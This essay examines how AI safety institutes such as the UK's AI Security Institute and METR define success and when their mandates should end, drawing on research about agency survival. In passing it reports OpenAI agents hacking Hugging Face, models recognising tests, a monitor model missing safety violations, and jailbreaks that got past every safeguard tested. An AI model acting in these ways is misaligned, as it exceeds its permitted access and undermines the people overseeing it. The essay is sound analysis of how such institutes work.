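# How AI safety institutions should define success and decide when their mandate ends

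## Safety institutions, their mandates and what it means to finish one

An AI safety institution is any body whose job is to reduce or measure danger from artificial intelligence. Some are part of government, some are independent evaluators, and some are teams inside the companies that build AI systems. The dangers include people using AI to make weapons or break into computers, and AI systems acting against their developers' intentions and escaping their control. Because each institution exists to deal with a danger, someone will eventually have to decide whether it has done its job and whether that job can be finished. People can settle in advance how to make that decision, but they first need to understand what the institutions do.

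### What the institutions do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside the British government with more than 100 technical staff. Much of its work is testing. Developers give it new models, often before public release, and its staff try to get the models to do harmful things. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute said it had induced AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. Other staff research safeguards and ways to oversee AI systems, and the institute also funds outside scientists to do this research.

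AISI also advises the government. In November 2026 it wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI, and he asked it to publish the letter, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI also does some work on incidents, studying with the National Cyber Security Centre how government should respond when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) cause an emergency. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they are studying this because such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

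METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It measures what agents can do, assesses whether they might take actions no human intended, and publishes its findings. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026). METR also investigates incidents. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating how the agents had behaved and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

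Safety staff inside an AI company do similar work with more direct access to the models, and they can act on what they find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a typical case. The company had let some employees use a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. An outside evaluator could not have done this in the same way, because the model was still in internal use and only the company could decide to pause access.

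### Who gives a mandate and who can end it

A *mandate* is the set of duties and powers that a law, ministers, funders or a company's leaders give a body. The powers matter as much as the duties. AISI has the task of testing advanced models, but it has no legal power to make a company hand one over, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. Giving it that power would take legislation.

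AISI gets its mandate from ministers. In July 2026 Burnham abolished the institute's department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The Cabinet Office announced the move in a short fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A minister with the power to move a body like this can usually close it too. Ending a body created by statute normally takes another statute, which is a slower and more public process.

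METR is a nonprofit whose donors can stop giving and whose board can change its mission or close it. It takes no money from AI companies, although it uses free access to their models. METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as crucial to the organization's choice of research. Inside a company, executives can create a safety team, rewrite its duties or disband it, and they rarely need consent from anyone outside the firm.

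People with no authority over an institution's mandate can still stop its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the access, including a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it writes before it answers). OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post about the test. An institution can therefore keep its full mandate and be unable to carry it out, so anyone who later judges it will need to know whether it failed or was denied access.

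### The vocabulary of finishing

An *output* is what a body produces, such as a test report. An *outcome* is the change in the world that its founders created it to bring about, such as developers finding dangerous faults before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had tested 16 models by January 2025 but had not yet shown that its testing made AI systems safer. It often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Outcomes are harder to observe than outputs, and even when a company fixes a fault, its own engineers may have found it independently.

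A *success criterion* states in advance what observers must see for a duty to count as done well. It is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show that it was not met. "Contribute to safer AI" is not falsifiable in practice, because almost any activity fits it. A more specific criterion would be "tests before release catch every type of serious failure that later appears in use". A single missed failure would show that this was not met, and OpenAI had one with its long-running model. The criterion is probably too strict for a real charter, but it would be clear whether the tests had met it.

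A *finite duty* ends when the body meets its criterion, which is then called a *completion criterion*. AISI currently has a finite duty to publish details of new international standards, which the Prime Minister's Office says it will do before the next meeting of the G20, the group of major economies, in Miami. The duty ends when the document is published, whatever governments then do with it.

A *standing duty* recurs for as long as the monitored activity continues. The essay *How I think about METR’s theory of change* describes METR's strategy as trying continually to answer how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are. Each answer soon goes out of date, because a clean result on this year's models is weak evidence about next year's. A standing duty can still have success criteria, which a judge might apply once a year, but it can't be completed while companies keep building new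 models. A body can give up such a duty only by passing it to someone else, or because the activity has stopped or no longer needs monitoring.

A *trigger* is the date, event or measured threshold that ends a mandate or starts a review. It might be 31 December 2030, a new law that gives a regulator the same duty, or two years of testing in which nobody finds a serious fault. A trigger differs from a completion criterion because a date can arrive before the work is done. A *sunset clause* ends a law or body on a set date unless someone renews it. For example, an institute might close after five years unless parliament votes to keep it. A *sunset review* is a formal examination, before that date, of whether the body is still needed. Outside examiners might start the institute's review in its fourth year.

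*Goal displacement* occurs when an organization replaces its original aim with another, often its own survival or its own procedures. For example, an evaluator that set out to find dangerous faults might come to care mostly about how many tests it runs. *Problem perpetuation* occurs when an organization preserves itself by keeping alive or redefining the problem it was created to solve. Staff might lower the threshold for calling a fault "serious" each time serious faults become rare. How often organizations behave in these ways is a question for research on organizational survival.

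Outsiders can find it hard to tell problem perpetuation from honest revision. METR's description of its mission used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes among the things AI systems would one day do. METR has since removed that item because AI systems can now do it. In a field changing this quickly, a safety body that never revised its account of the danger would be doing its job badly.

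*Residual duties* are tasks that continue after a mandate ends and must pass to someone else, such as keeping confidential test results secure after an evaluator has closed. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For instance, a company might argue that an AI agent can safely edit the company's internal code because the agent cannot reach the internet and a person approves every change.

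### Two ways to get the ending wrong

A safety body can outlast the need for it, or the need can outlast the body.

If an institution continues after its work is done, money and scarce technical staff stay tied up in work that no longer protects anyone. Companies keep preparing models for needless tests, and those tests may reassure the public when the real danger has moved elsewhere. If an institution closes too early, the danger remains and nobody with the right skills or access is watching it. The staff find other jobs, developers have no reason to keep sharing unreleased models, and the gap may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

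Whether it is worse to close a safety institute too soon or keep it open too long depends on how bad the danger could be and how quickly anyone could rebuild the institute. Someone who expects AI to threaten human control within a few years will accept a good deal of waste to avoid closing an institute too soon, while someone who thinks the danger is modest, or that ordinary regulators could handle it, will not. Good criteria let both people say in advance what evidence would change their minds about a particular institute, even though the criteria don't settle the disagreement.

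At the end of 2026, the need for AISI's work looks far from over. AISI wrote in its letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that on the present course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Because AISI's assessment of the danger also affects the case for its own budget, there is reason to want someone else to judge whether the institute should continue. This doesn't imply that the letter is wrong, and OpenAI's admission that its tests missed new kinds of failure supports its assessment.

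Governments also close bodies for reasons that have little to do with whether the work is finished. Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when it was three years old. The department had its critics, as Ball (2026) notes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, but the official explanation was that science and technology policy should run through the whole of government rather than sit in a silo. Ministers could have made that argument however many of its aims the department had met. A completion criterion would not have stopped them, but it would have let everyone else see which duties were unfinished when the closure was announced.

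If a body defines success only after its results are in, whoever writes the criterion can choose one that gives the verdict they want. TIME's account of AISI illustrates the problem. Suppose two people had written a criterion for the institute's first year in January 2025. An admirer who knew that the count stood at 16 might have proposed "test at least ten models". A sceptic who knew how little the institute disclosed might have proposed "publish proof that a developer changed a model because of a test". Both criteria are reasonable and falsifiable in form, but each author already knew the verdict, so it would reflect what the author wanted and not whether the institute was needed. A director who wants to carry on can always find a worthy aim that remains unmet, and a minister who wants to save money can find one that the body met long ago. A criterion written after the fact therefore does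 not guard against keeping a body open too long or closing it too early.

Safety institutions should write down their success criteria but be able to revise them, because people learn what matters by doing the work. A criterion from 2023 may look naive by 2026, and OpenAI could hardly have listed in advance the failures that its long-running model went on to show. If an institution revises its criteria before the next round of results, under a rule agreed earlier, it can still fail to meet them.

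### The order of the work

The order of steps matters when setting an end condition for a safety body. Its designers first separate finite duties from standing ones, because a completion criterion for a duty that recurs with every new model will either never be met or be met by mistake. They then write criteria for each duty, based on outcomes if these can be observed. If not, they use outputs and say openly that they are doing so. Only then can they sensibly choose what will trigger the end of the mandate. A fixed date suits a body whose founders are unsure what they will learn, while a measured threshold requires a reliable measurement.

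The next step is to choose who will judge whether the institution has met its goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced it had reached a goal set the previous autumn, to have an "automated research intern". The goal concerned what AI can do, not safety, but the way it was judged is relevant to safety institutions. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observes that the same company chose the target, defined it, made the measurements and awarded the grade. The result may be accurate, but outsiders have to take it on trust, which is a lot to ask when an institution's survival depends on the grade it gives itself.

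Planning the closure is the designers' last step, but they should do it long before anyone expects to need it. The plan names who will take over each remaining duty, who will keep the records and what will happen to the staff. British ministers abolished their technology department in July 2026. In September they admitted that parts of it still had nowhere to go, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

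## Do organizations outlive their missions? What the evidence shows

The best-known organization to have finished its mission is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to care for polio patients and pay for research. It asked ordinary people to send in dimes through a fundraising drive called the March of Dimes, and later took that name as its own. The foundation paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and for a 1954 field trial of about 1.8 million schoolchildren. In April 1955 the trial's director announced that the vaccine worked. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from more than 57,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

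That left a national network of volunteers, and a staff who knew how to raise money and fund research, with much less to do. In 1958 the foundation announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis. It soon dropped arthritis, but it has worked on birth defects ever since and later added premature birth.

The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's local volunteers shortly before this change. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he described how some organizations that reach their goal adopt another, which he called a succession of goals. He expected the foundation to do the same. Many volunteers valued the foundation as a way for a community to get things done, as well as a campaign against one disease.

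The foundation plainly did not perpetuate the problem of polio. It financed the vaccine that removed its reason to exist, and it ordered doses from manufacturers before the trial's results were in so that children could have them sooner. It openly announced its new focus on birth defects, so donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. Birth defects were a real problem, and a new charity would have needed years to build the same network.

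The process was weak because the people who ran the foundation chose its next mission themselves, and they were looking for one that suited the organization they already had. Nobody outside had to agree that birth defects were the best use of the money. On balance, the change still looks like a sensible reuse of a working organization, partly because donors could decide every year whether to keep giving. A government institute that picks a new mission doesn't face that yearly check, which is a reason to have someone outside it approve the choice.

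The Townsend movement campaigned in the 1930s for a generous federal pension for old people. It lost much of its purpose after Congress created Social Security in 1935 and the economy recovered during the war. Sheldon Messinger, who studied its decline in the 1950s, found that its leaders had turned to selling vitamins and running social events to hold the membership together. The pension plan remained the official aim, but most of the work now served to keep the organization going, a pattern known as goal displacement.

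So both things happen. Case studies can't show how often, because scholars choose organizations with interesting histories. For that, someone has to count.

### How long government agencies live

Senator James Byrnes told the US Senate in 1933 that a federal bureau was the nearest thing on earth to immortality, according to Cato Institute's *Who said*. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count of how many agencies survive in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 agencies he listed from 1923, 148 still existed in 1973 and 27 (15%) did not. Reason's review of the book, *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, took the answer to the book's title to be yes.

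A second count a quarter of a century later had a very different result. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the US government's manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, a majority of them (251) had been closed, merged out of existence or remade as something else. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

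Lewis also misreports Kaufman's figures as 27 terminations among 421 agencies, which would be only 6%. The denominator should be 175, because the 421 includes agencies founded after 1923 that still existed in 1973, and Kaufman's method could never have recorded one of those as terminated.

The two studies cover periods of almost equal length, which allows a rough comparison of their yearly rates. Kaufman's agencies disappeared at about 0.3% a year. Lewis's data contain 251 terminations in 6,550 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency existing for one calendar year), or about 3.8% a year, which is more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

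Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman began with agencies that existed in 1923, so he would have missed one founded in 1930 and closed in 1945. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 federal bodies created in Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936, and found that 54% lasted no longer than 12 years. Sixteen still existed in 2007. Kaufman's design would have caught the long-lived bodies but missed nearly all the others. Boin and colleagues quote his admission that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

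Kaufman also studied only agencies inside executive departments, which may be better protected than independent commissions. Many of his agencies carried out core functions of the state, which governments rarely give up. Lewis's postwar agencies included newer and more contested programmes. The studies therefore differ in the agencies' age, type of work and period, and we cannot tell from the two totals alone how much each contributes to the difference between them.

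The results also depend on how a study defines termination. Lewis did not count an agency as terminated if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body. He did count it if its name, location and functions had all changed, even when its staff continued some of the same work. Boin and colleagues counted mergers and splits as terminations. Lewis points out that politicians often close agencies but seldom end the functions those agencies perform. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency but moved most of its staff and duties into the US Geological Survey.

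None of these studies measured whether an agency had finished its job. Lewis studied political conditions and found that an agency was about 67% more likely to be closed in a given year if the president was from a different party than the one in office when it was created. Unified control of Congress and the White House roughly doubled the risk. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The results were the same when deliberately temporary agencies were excluded, so planned endings don't explain them.

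Politics isn't the whole explanation either. Boin and colleagues found that a Democratic president and Congress had abolished 83% of the New Deal bodies that ended, so most were closed by the party that had created them. They consider the simple idea that an agency ends when its purpose becomes obsolete. The Steamboat Inspection Service fits this idea well, but the Federal Helium Reserve does not. The government set up the reserve in the 1920s to supply airships, and it lasted into the 1990s, although by then its helium had other uses in rockets and laboratories.

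Wider comparisons also suggest that government bodies are not unusually durable. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 published studies of organizational death and excluded 12 for bias or extreme results. The highest average death rates were in the American federal government, not among private firms as Glor had expected.

AISI, the UK institute, resembles the vulnerable agencies in Lewis's data more than the durable ones in Kaufman's. It is young, ministers created it without a statute, and its political backing could change at an election. British and American government differ, so the percentages don't carry over. But designers who make such a body very easy to close because they assume it will outlive its mission may be guarding against the less likely error.

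### Why organizations drift from their aims

An organization can keep to its purpose for decades or lose it in three years. For more than a century, sociologists have been explaining how organizations lose their purpose.

In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels studied socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. He argued that a mass party needs full-time officials, who gain skills, salaries and standing that they would lose if the party collapsed. They therefore come to avoid strikes and confrontations that might provoke the state into crushing it, and a party founded to overturn the social order ends up protecting its offices and newspapers. A safety institute that depends on companies for access to models could similarly survive and look busy by softening its findings to keep that access.

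*Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, a 1940 essay by Robert Merton, describes a less obvious way for an organization to lose sight of its purpose, which can happen without greed or laziness. The organization trains its officials to follow rules that serve the purpose, and their careers come to depend on following them. Eventually the officials follow the rules even where doing so defeats the purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials ruled that Balchen could not yet become a citizen because his time in Antarctica on Byrd's American expedition had broken his continuous residence in the United States. An evaluator could similarly keep running a test because the protocol requires it, even though every new model passes.

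Economists have put more weight on money. William Niskanen, in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, since pay, prestige and influence tend to rise with it. The politicians who fund the bureau know how much they value its work but not what the work really costs. The bureau offers them a set amount of work for a set budget, which they can only accept or reject. It can therefore grow until the total value of its work to the politicians barely covers the total cost.

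Suppose, for example, that Q units of testing are worth 10Q − Q²/2 to ministers, in millions of pounds, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Each unit costs £6 million. Ministers would do best to buy four units, because the value of one more, 10 − Q, has then fallen to £6 million. They would pay £24 million for work worth £32 million to them. The bureau instead offers eight units for £48 million, which is exactly what eight units are worth to ministers, so they gain nothing by refusing. When marginal value and marginal cost are straight lines, as here, the bureau ends up twice the best size, unless extra units stop being worth anything to ministers before it gets that big.

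Critics challenged nearly every assumption in Niskanen's model. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that managers care about the money left over after the work is done, which they can spend as they like, rather than the total budget. Niskanen later accepted much of this. Gary Miller and Terry Moe pointed out in 1983 that legislators need not accept a take-it-or-leave-it offer, since they can hide how much they value the work and demand a price for each level of output. Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials often prefer a small, elite unit close to ministers to a large department full of routine work, a description that fits a technical institute in the Cabinet Office fairly well.

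Lewis's numbers also count against Niskanen's model, because politicians who close nearly 4% of agencies a year have more power over them than the model assumes. The model is better at explaining why an agency might be too large than why it would outlive its mission. It is still a good reason not to let an institute be the only source of information about what its own work costs.

### Seeing more of a problem as it shrinks

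Michels and Niskanen both start from what officials stand to gain, but a set of psychology experiments suggests that people can keep a problem alive without gaining anything.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which people saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For some participants, the mix of shades stayed the same. For others, after the first 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range fell in stages from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these participants began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect, and even when they told them to resist it and paid them for being consistent.

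The team then tested judgments that matter more. They showed participants 800 computer-generated faces that ranged from threatening to harmless, and as threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral ones as threatening. They also asked people to act as a research ethics board and rule on 240 proposed studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants started to reject innocuous ones.

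Later work suggests that the effect is real but depends on the conditions. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues reproduced it with coloured dots when participants received no feedback. When the researchers told participants after each dot whether they had been right, the effect reversed, and people became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue. In *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes* (2025), McDonagh and Sweeny found that people's tendency to read faces negatively resists changes in the prevalence of anger. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, still lists the 2018 paper as needing replication with new data.

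This matters for a safety institute because its staff decide whether a model's behaviour counts as a serious fault. If serious faults become rare, even honest graders with secure jobs might start failing behaviour they would once have passed. Their work is also closer to the version of the experiment without feedback, since nobody can tell them soon afterwards whether a doubtful transcript was dangerous. But unlike the people looking at dots, professional graders have written definitions and colleagues who can disagree with them. No one appears to have run the experiment on AI evaluators, though it would cost little.

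When faults are rare, graders can also make the opposite mistake and overlook real ones. People who search X-rays or luggage for something they seldom find tend to miss it more often when it does appear. If an institute's graders became too lax, it would report that the problem was nearly solved, and ministers might close the institute because of that report.

### The charge against AI safety bodies

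The best-known accusation that AI safety institutions perpetuate themselves comes from the investor Marc Andreessen. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that AI safety experts and risk researchers had become a profession, that "they are paid to be doomers", and that people should judge their statements with that in mind. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has traced how a small number of donors fund many of the organizations that warn of human extinction. She argues that what looks like a broad consensus is due in large part to these donors' money.

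In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a related accusation. He said Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, which means using alarm to win rules that burden its rivals. This could be true of a company even if every independent evaluator were honest, so the charge needs separate evidence.

One reply is that an interest in a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. Firefighters have an interest in people fearing fires, but fires are still dangerous. Andreessen's argument would also apply to him, since his firm invests in AI companies. And government safety work is not an obvious way to get rich from AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has drawn top technical staff into government while paying less than the private sector, where most of them could work on building the models.

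These replies answer the crude charge that researchers say whatever keeps the money coming, but not the version that follows from Merton or the dot study, in which sincere people slowly lose track of what they were measuring. They also don't fully answer Weiss-Blatt's point. If donors prefer to fund people who are already worried, the field can lean towards worry even if everyone in it is honest.

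The AI Security Institute (AISI) has at least published good news, which an organization trying to justify its continued existence could have left out. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarized two years of testing. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of the report, the institute found that safeguards were improving. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting past a model's protections, had risen from minutes to several hours, though they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

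### Signs that an observer could check

An organization's conduct is easier to observe than its motives. Each sign in the table below could come from an organization trying to keep itself going, but each also has an honest explanation, so an observer needs more evidence to tell which applies.

| Possible sign of perpetuation | Honest explanation | What would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a serious fault widens after serious faults become rare | New models can do new kinds of harm | Whether graders now fail old cases that they once passed |
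| The institute stops publishing a measure that was improving | The test has become too easy to be useful | Whether it publishes the final results and its reason for stopping |
| A new duty appears just as an old one nears completion | A skilled team is useful elsewhere | Whether outsiders would have created a new body for that duty |
| Every report recommends more work for the institute | The danger is growing and few others have the skills | Whether the institute has ever recommended handing work to someone else |
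| Warnings carry no date and no measure | The science is young | Whether the authors say what would change their minds |

The check on old cases follows from the dot experiments. An institute could keep a few hundred graded transcripts from its first year and mix some of them, unmarked, into each later year's work. If graders in 2028 fail transcripts that their predecessors passed in 2026, the standard has become stricter. The change might be justified, but the check would let everyone know it had happened.

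In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says that its list of risk areas "may change over time" as it learns how severe and how common new risks are. This flexibility is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but an institution could abuse it, so a dated record of each change and the reason for it would be useful.

Avoiding scrutiny is only a weak sign that an organization has outlived its mission. In September 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when members would be away. But the request was sent in July, the month ministers abolished the institute's department, so disruption explains the delay at least as well as evasion does.

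### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November, the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned about human oversight in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The letter is a good test because sceptics and supporters can both explain why the institute would send it.

The institute had its own reasons to want attention. In September it had temporarily lost access to the leading companies' new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. After the letter, the Prime Minister's Office offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other governments. Money is a less convincing motive, because the Budget had already put another £500 million into a group of programmes that included testing frontier AI, cyber defences and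 protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

An institute with justified worries and one that wanted a bigger role would both have sent such a letter, so the letter isn't evidence for either explanation. Useful evidence has to be much more likely under one explanation than the other.

The letter's central claim, that capabilities could advance faster than oversight, doesn't help much here. The authors deserve credit for admitting doubt, but if AI stays under control for ten years, the claim will still have been true, because it was only about what could happen.

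The supporting claims are easier to check. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports several of them:

- Anthropic said that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.
- OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, leaving out shares.
- In AISI's own evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it was also shown the model's chain of thought.
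- The same model suspected in 85% of runs that someone was testing it.

The first two figures come from companies that gain nothing from a larger AISI budget, so they are better evidence than anything the institute could assert itself. They support the claim that AI is taking over AI research, but they don't directly show whether oversight is failing. For that, the letter relies on the institute's own tests.

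The finding about suspicion makes it harder to justify closing AISI one day. If a model behaves well in a test, the testers can always say it recognized the test, and they may well be right. But if AISI can explain away every good result this way, no result could count against its warning. To avoid this, it would have to say beforehand what would persuade it, such as several years in which records of real use showed no serious failure that the tests had missed.

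Repeating the transcript test could settle part of the matter. An outside group would keep a fixed set of transcripts with known violations, have each new leading model review them, and publish the share of violations the model missed. If the warning is accurate, that share should stay high or rise as AI systems take on more of the research. If it fell close to zero over two or three generations of models, this kind of oversight would be keeping up. Dropping the test at that point, or broadening the meaning of "violation", would suggest that the institute was self-serving, since an honest body would report the improvement and narrow its warning.

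The paper that launched the institute in November 2023 already listed loss of control among the things it would test for, long before safeguards against misuse improved. That timing counts against a sceptic who argues that the worry has already moved to loss of control when those safeguards got better. The sceptic could point out that the trends report found the safeguards improving, and that the letter a year later was mostly about losing control of AI systems that build other AI systems.

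On present evidence, the letter looks more like an accurate warning than a self-serving one. But that judgment relies heavily on the figures for Astra, which come from the body whose future depends on them. METR or another country's institute could rerun that test, and a miss rate far below 19% would be the first solid evidence for the sceptics' view.

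## What AI safety institutes are charged to do, and which duties can be finished

Founding documents usually define an AI safety institute's mission as a list of duties. The list tends to mix jobs that a small team could finish in a month with jobs that will last as long as companies build AI. Whoever sets an end condition has to separate the two first. The history of an American aviation regulator shows why this matters. Congress closed it on schedule without interrupting the work that had to continue.

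### How Congress closed an aviation regulator

For about forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between which American cities and what fares they could charge. By the 1970s many economists thought the system mainly protected airlines from competition. One of them, Alfred Kahn, became the board's chairman in 1977 and pressed for an end to most of its powers. Congress agreed and passed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which ended the board's control over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over domestic fares a year later. The act also required the board to close at the end of 1984, and it did.

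Planes still needed inspecting, but safety was no longer the board's job. Congress had moved the board's safety rulemaking to what is now the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, and its crash investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967. By 1978, Congress could therefore abolish fare control without affecting safety inspections. If one body had still handled both fares and safety, its defenders could have answered every complaint about fares by warning about crashes.

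Fare control was a standing duty, since every new application from an airline brought more work. It ended because Congress decided that nobody needed to do it any more. Airlines went on setting fares, but the government stopped supervising them. The board never had to show that it had met a success criterion, and it's hard to say what finishing such a job would have meant.

Some tasks survived the closure, and most of them went to the Department of Transportation. One, a subsidy for flights to small towns that airlines might otherwise abandon, shows that a duty with an end date can still be a standing duty. Congress promised the subsidy for ten years in 1978, added another ten years in 1987, and removed the end date in 1996. The programme still runs. The original date reflected how long Congress was willing to commit itself, not whether small towns would be profitable to serve by then.

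### How to sort a list of duties

Lawmakers and ministers often combine several tasks in one duty, so the tasks have to be separated before deciding which can be finished. For example, an institute might be told to "develop and maintain tests of whether AI models can help someone make a biological weapon, and advise ministers on the results". Developing the tests is a finite task, completed once a usable first version exists. Maintaining them is a standing task, because models and laboratory methods change. Advising ministers is also a standing task, at least while new models keep arriving.

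The person sorting the duties asks whether each one, once done well, would need doing again because of a new model, a new kind of attack or the passage of time. Duties that would need repeating are standing. The rest are finite, and for each of these the sorter writes down the last act in terms an outsider could check, such as "the institute has published the tests and two other laboratories have run them".

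The note for a standing duty should instead name the activity that makes the duty necessary and the most likely way the duty could end. For example, an institute's duty could be to "test new models until a regulator has the staff and legal power to do so." Most people who write mandates leave out this note because the work seems endless.

Some entries in the list of duties are hopes, such as "Ensure national leadership in AI." No employee can be assigned to do this, and no observation will show that it is complete. It may belong in the preamble, but the people writing the mandate should either turn it into an outcome they can measure or keep it out of the list.

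It also helps to record whose cooperation each duty requires. An institute can publish a guide on its own, but it can't test a model that a company refuses to share.

Misjudging whether a duty can be finished can cause work to end too early or too late. Ministers who treat model testing as finite may close the institute after one reassuring year, just before a more dangerous model appears. If they treat a guidebook as a standing duty, the institute may keep a team and a budget for revising it every year, long after anyone reads it.

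It is sometimes unclear whether a duty can be finished. An order to "examine" a risk might mean writing one report or monitoring the risk indefinitely, and the wording alone often doesn't settle which. Whoever drafts the mandate has to decide, because otherwise the institute's staff will, and they have an interest in treating the duty as permanent.

### The British institute: a permanent body with conditional money

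In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), ministers gave the UK's AI Security Institute, as it is now called, a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This is quite a good outcome to set because it concerns the world outside the institute, and someone could check it by comparing what the institute told ministers to expect with what AI systems then did. But ministers didn't require that comparison or say how little surprise would be enough.

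The institute has three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and help governments, companies and researchers exchange information. Evaluation is clearly an ongoing duty. The institute can finish setting up channels for exchanging information, but using them is ongoing too.

The paper comes close to giving the institute's research a stopping rule. Ministers wrote that the institute would concentrate on research that others in universities and industry could not do or were not doing. This implies that it should drop a line of research once others have taken it up. The institute could easily review each project against this rule once a year and publish what it had dropped.

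The paper also limited the institute's accountability. The institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any AI system "safe" and would not be responsible for a company's decision to release a model. These limits are sensible for a body that relies on new and imperfect tests, but they make its success harder to judge. If a dangerous model reaches the public, the institute can truthfully say that it was not responsible for the release.

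Ministers sent mixed signals about whether the institute should ever end. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. Seven months later, ministers decided that the taskforce should become "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem" because its objective had become more pressing. That is a reason to continue for now, but it doesn't show that the need is permanent. At the same time, ministers divided the taskforce's work. Safety research and evaluation went to the institute, while finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capabilities stayed with the department.

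Ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement" for that much public money. This is the nearest thing in the paper to an end condition. One strength is that it puts the burden of proof on the institute, so failing to make a case counts against it.

The condition has larger weaknesses. It concerns the level of funding, so a failed test would justify shrinking the institute as easily as closing it. Ministers did not say when the institute must demonstrate the need, how the need would be measured or who would judge it. Because the institute itself must show the need, its leaders have a reason to stress the danger.

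#### What happened to the British duties

In 2023 ministers listed four areas for the institute's early evaluations: misuse by criminals and hostile states, effects on society such as biased decisions, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. They added that "as the Institute grows, these focuses are likely to expand".

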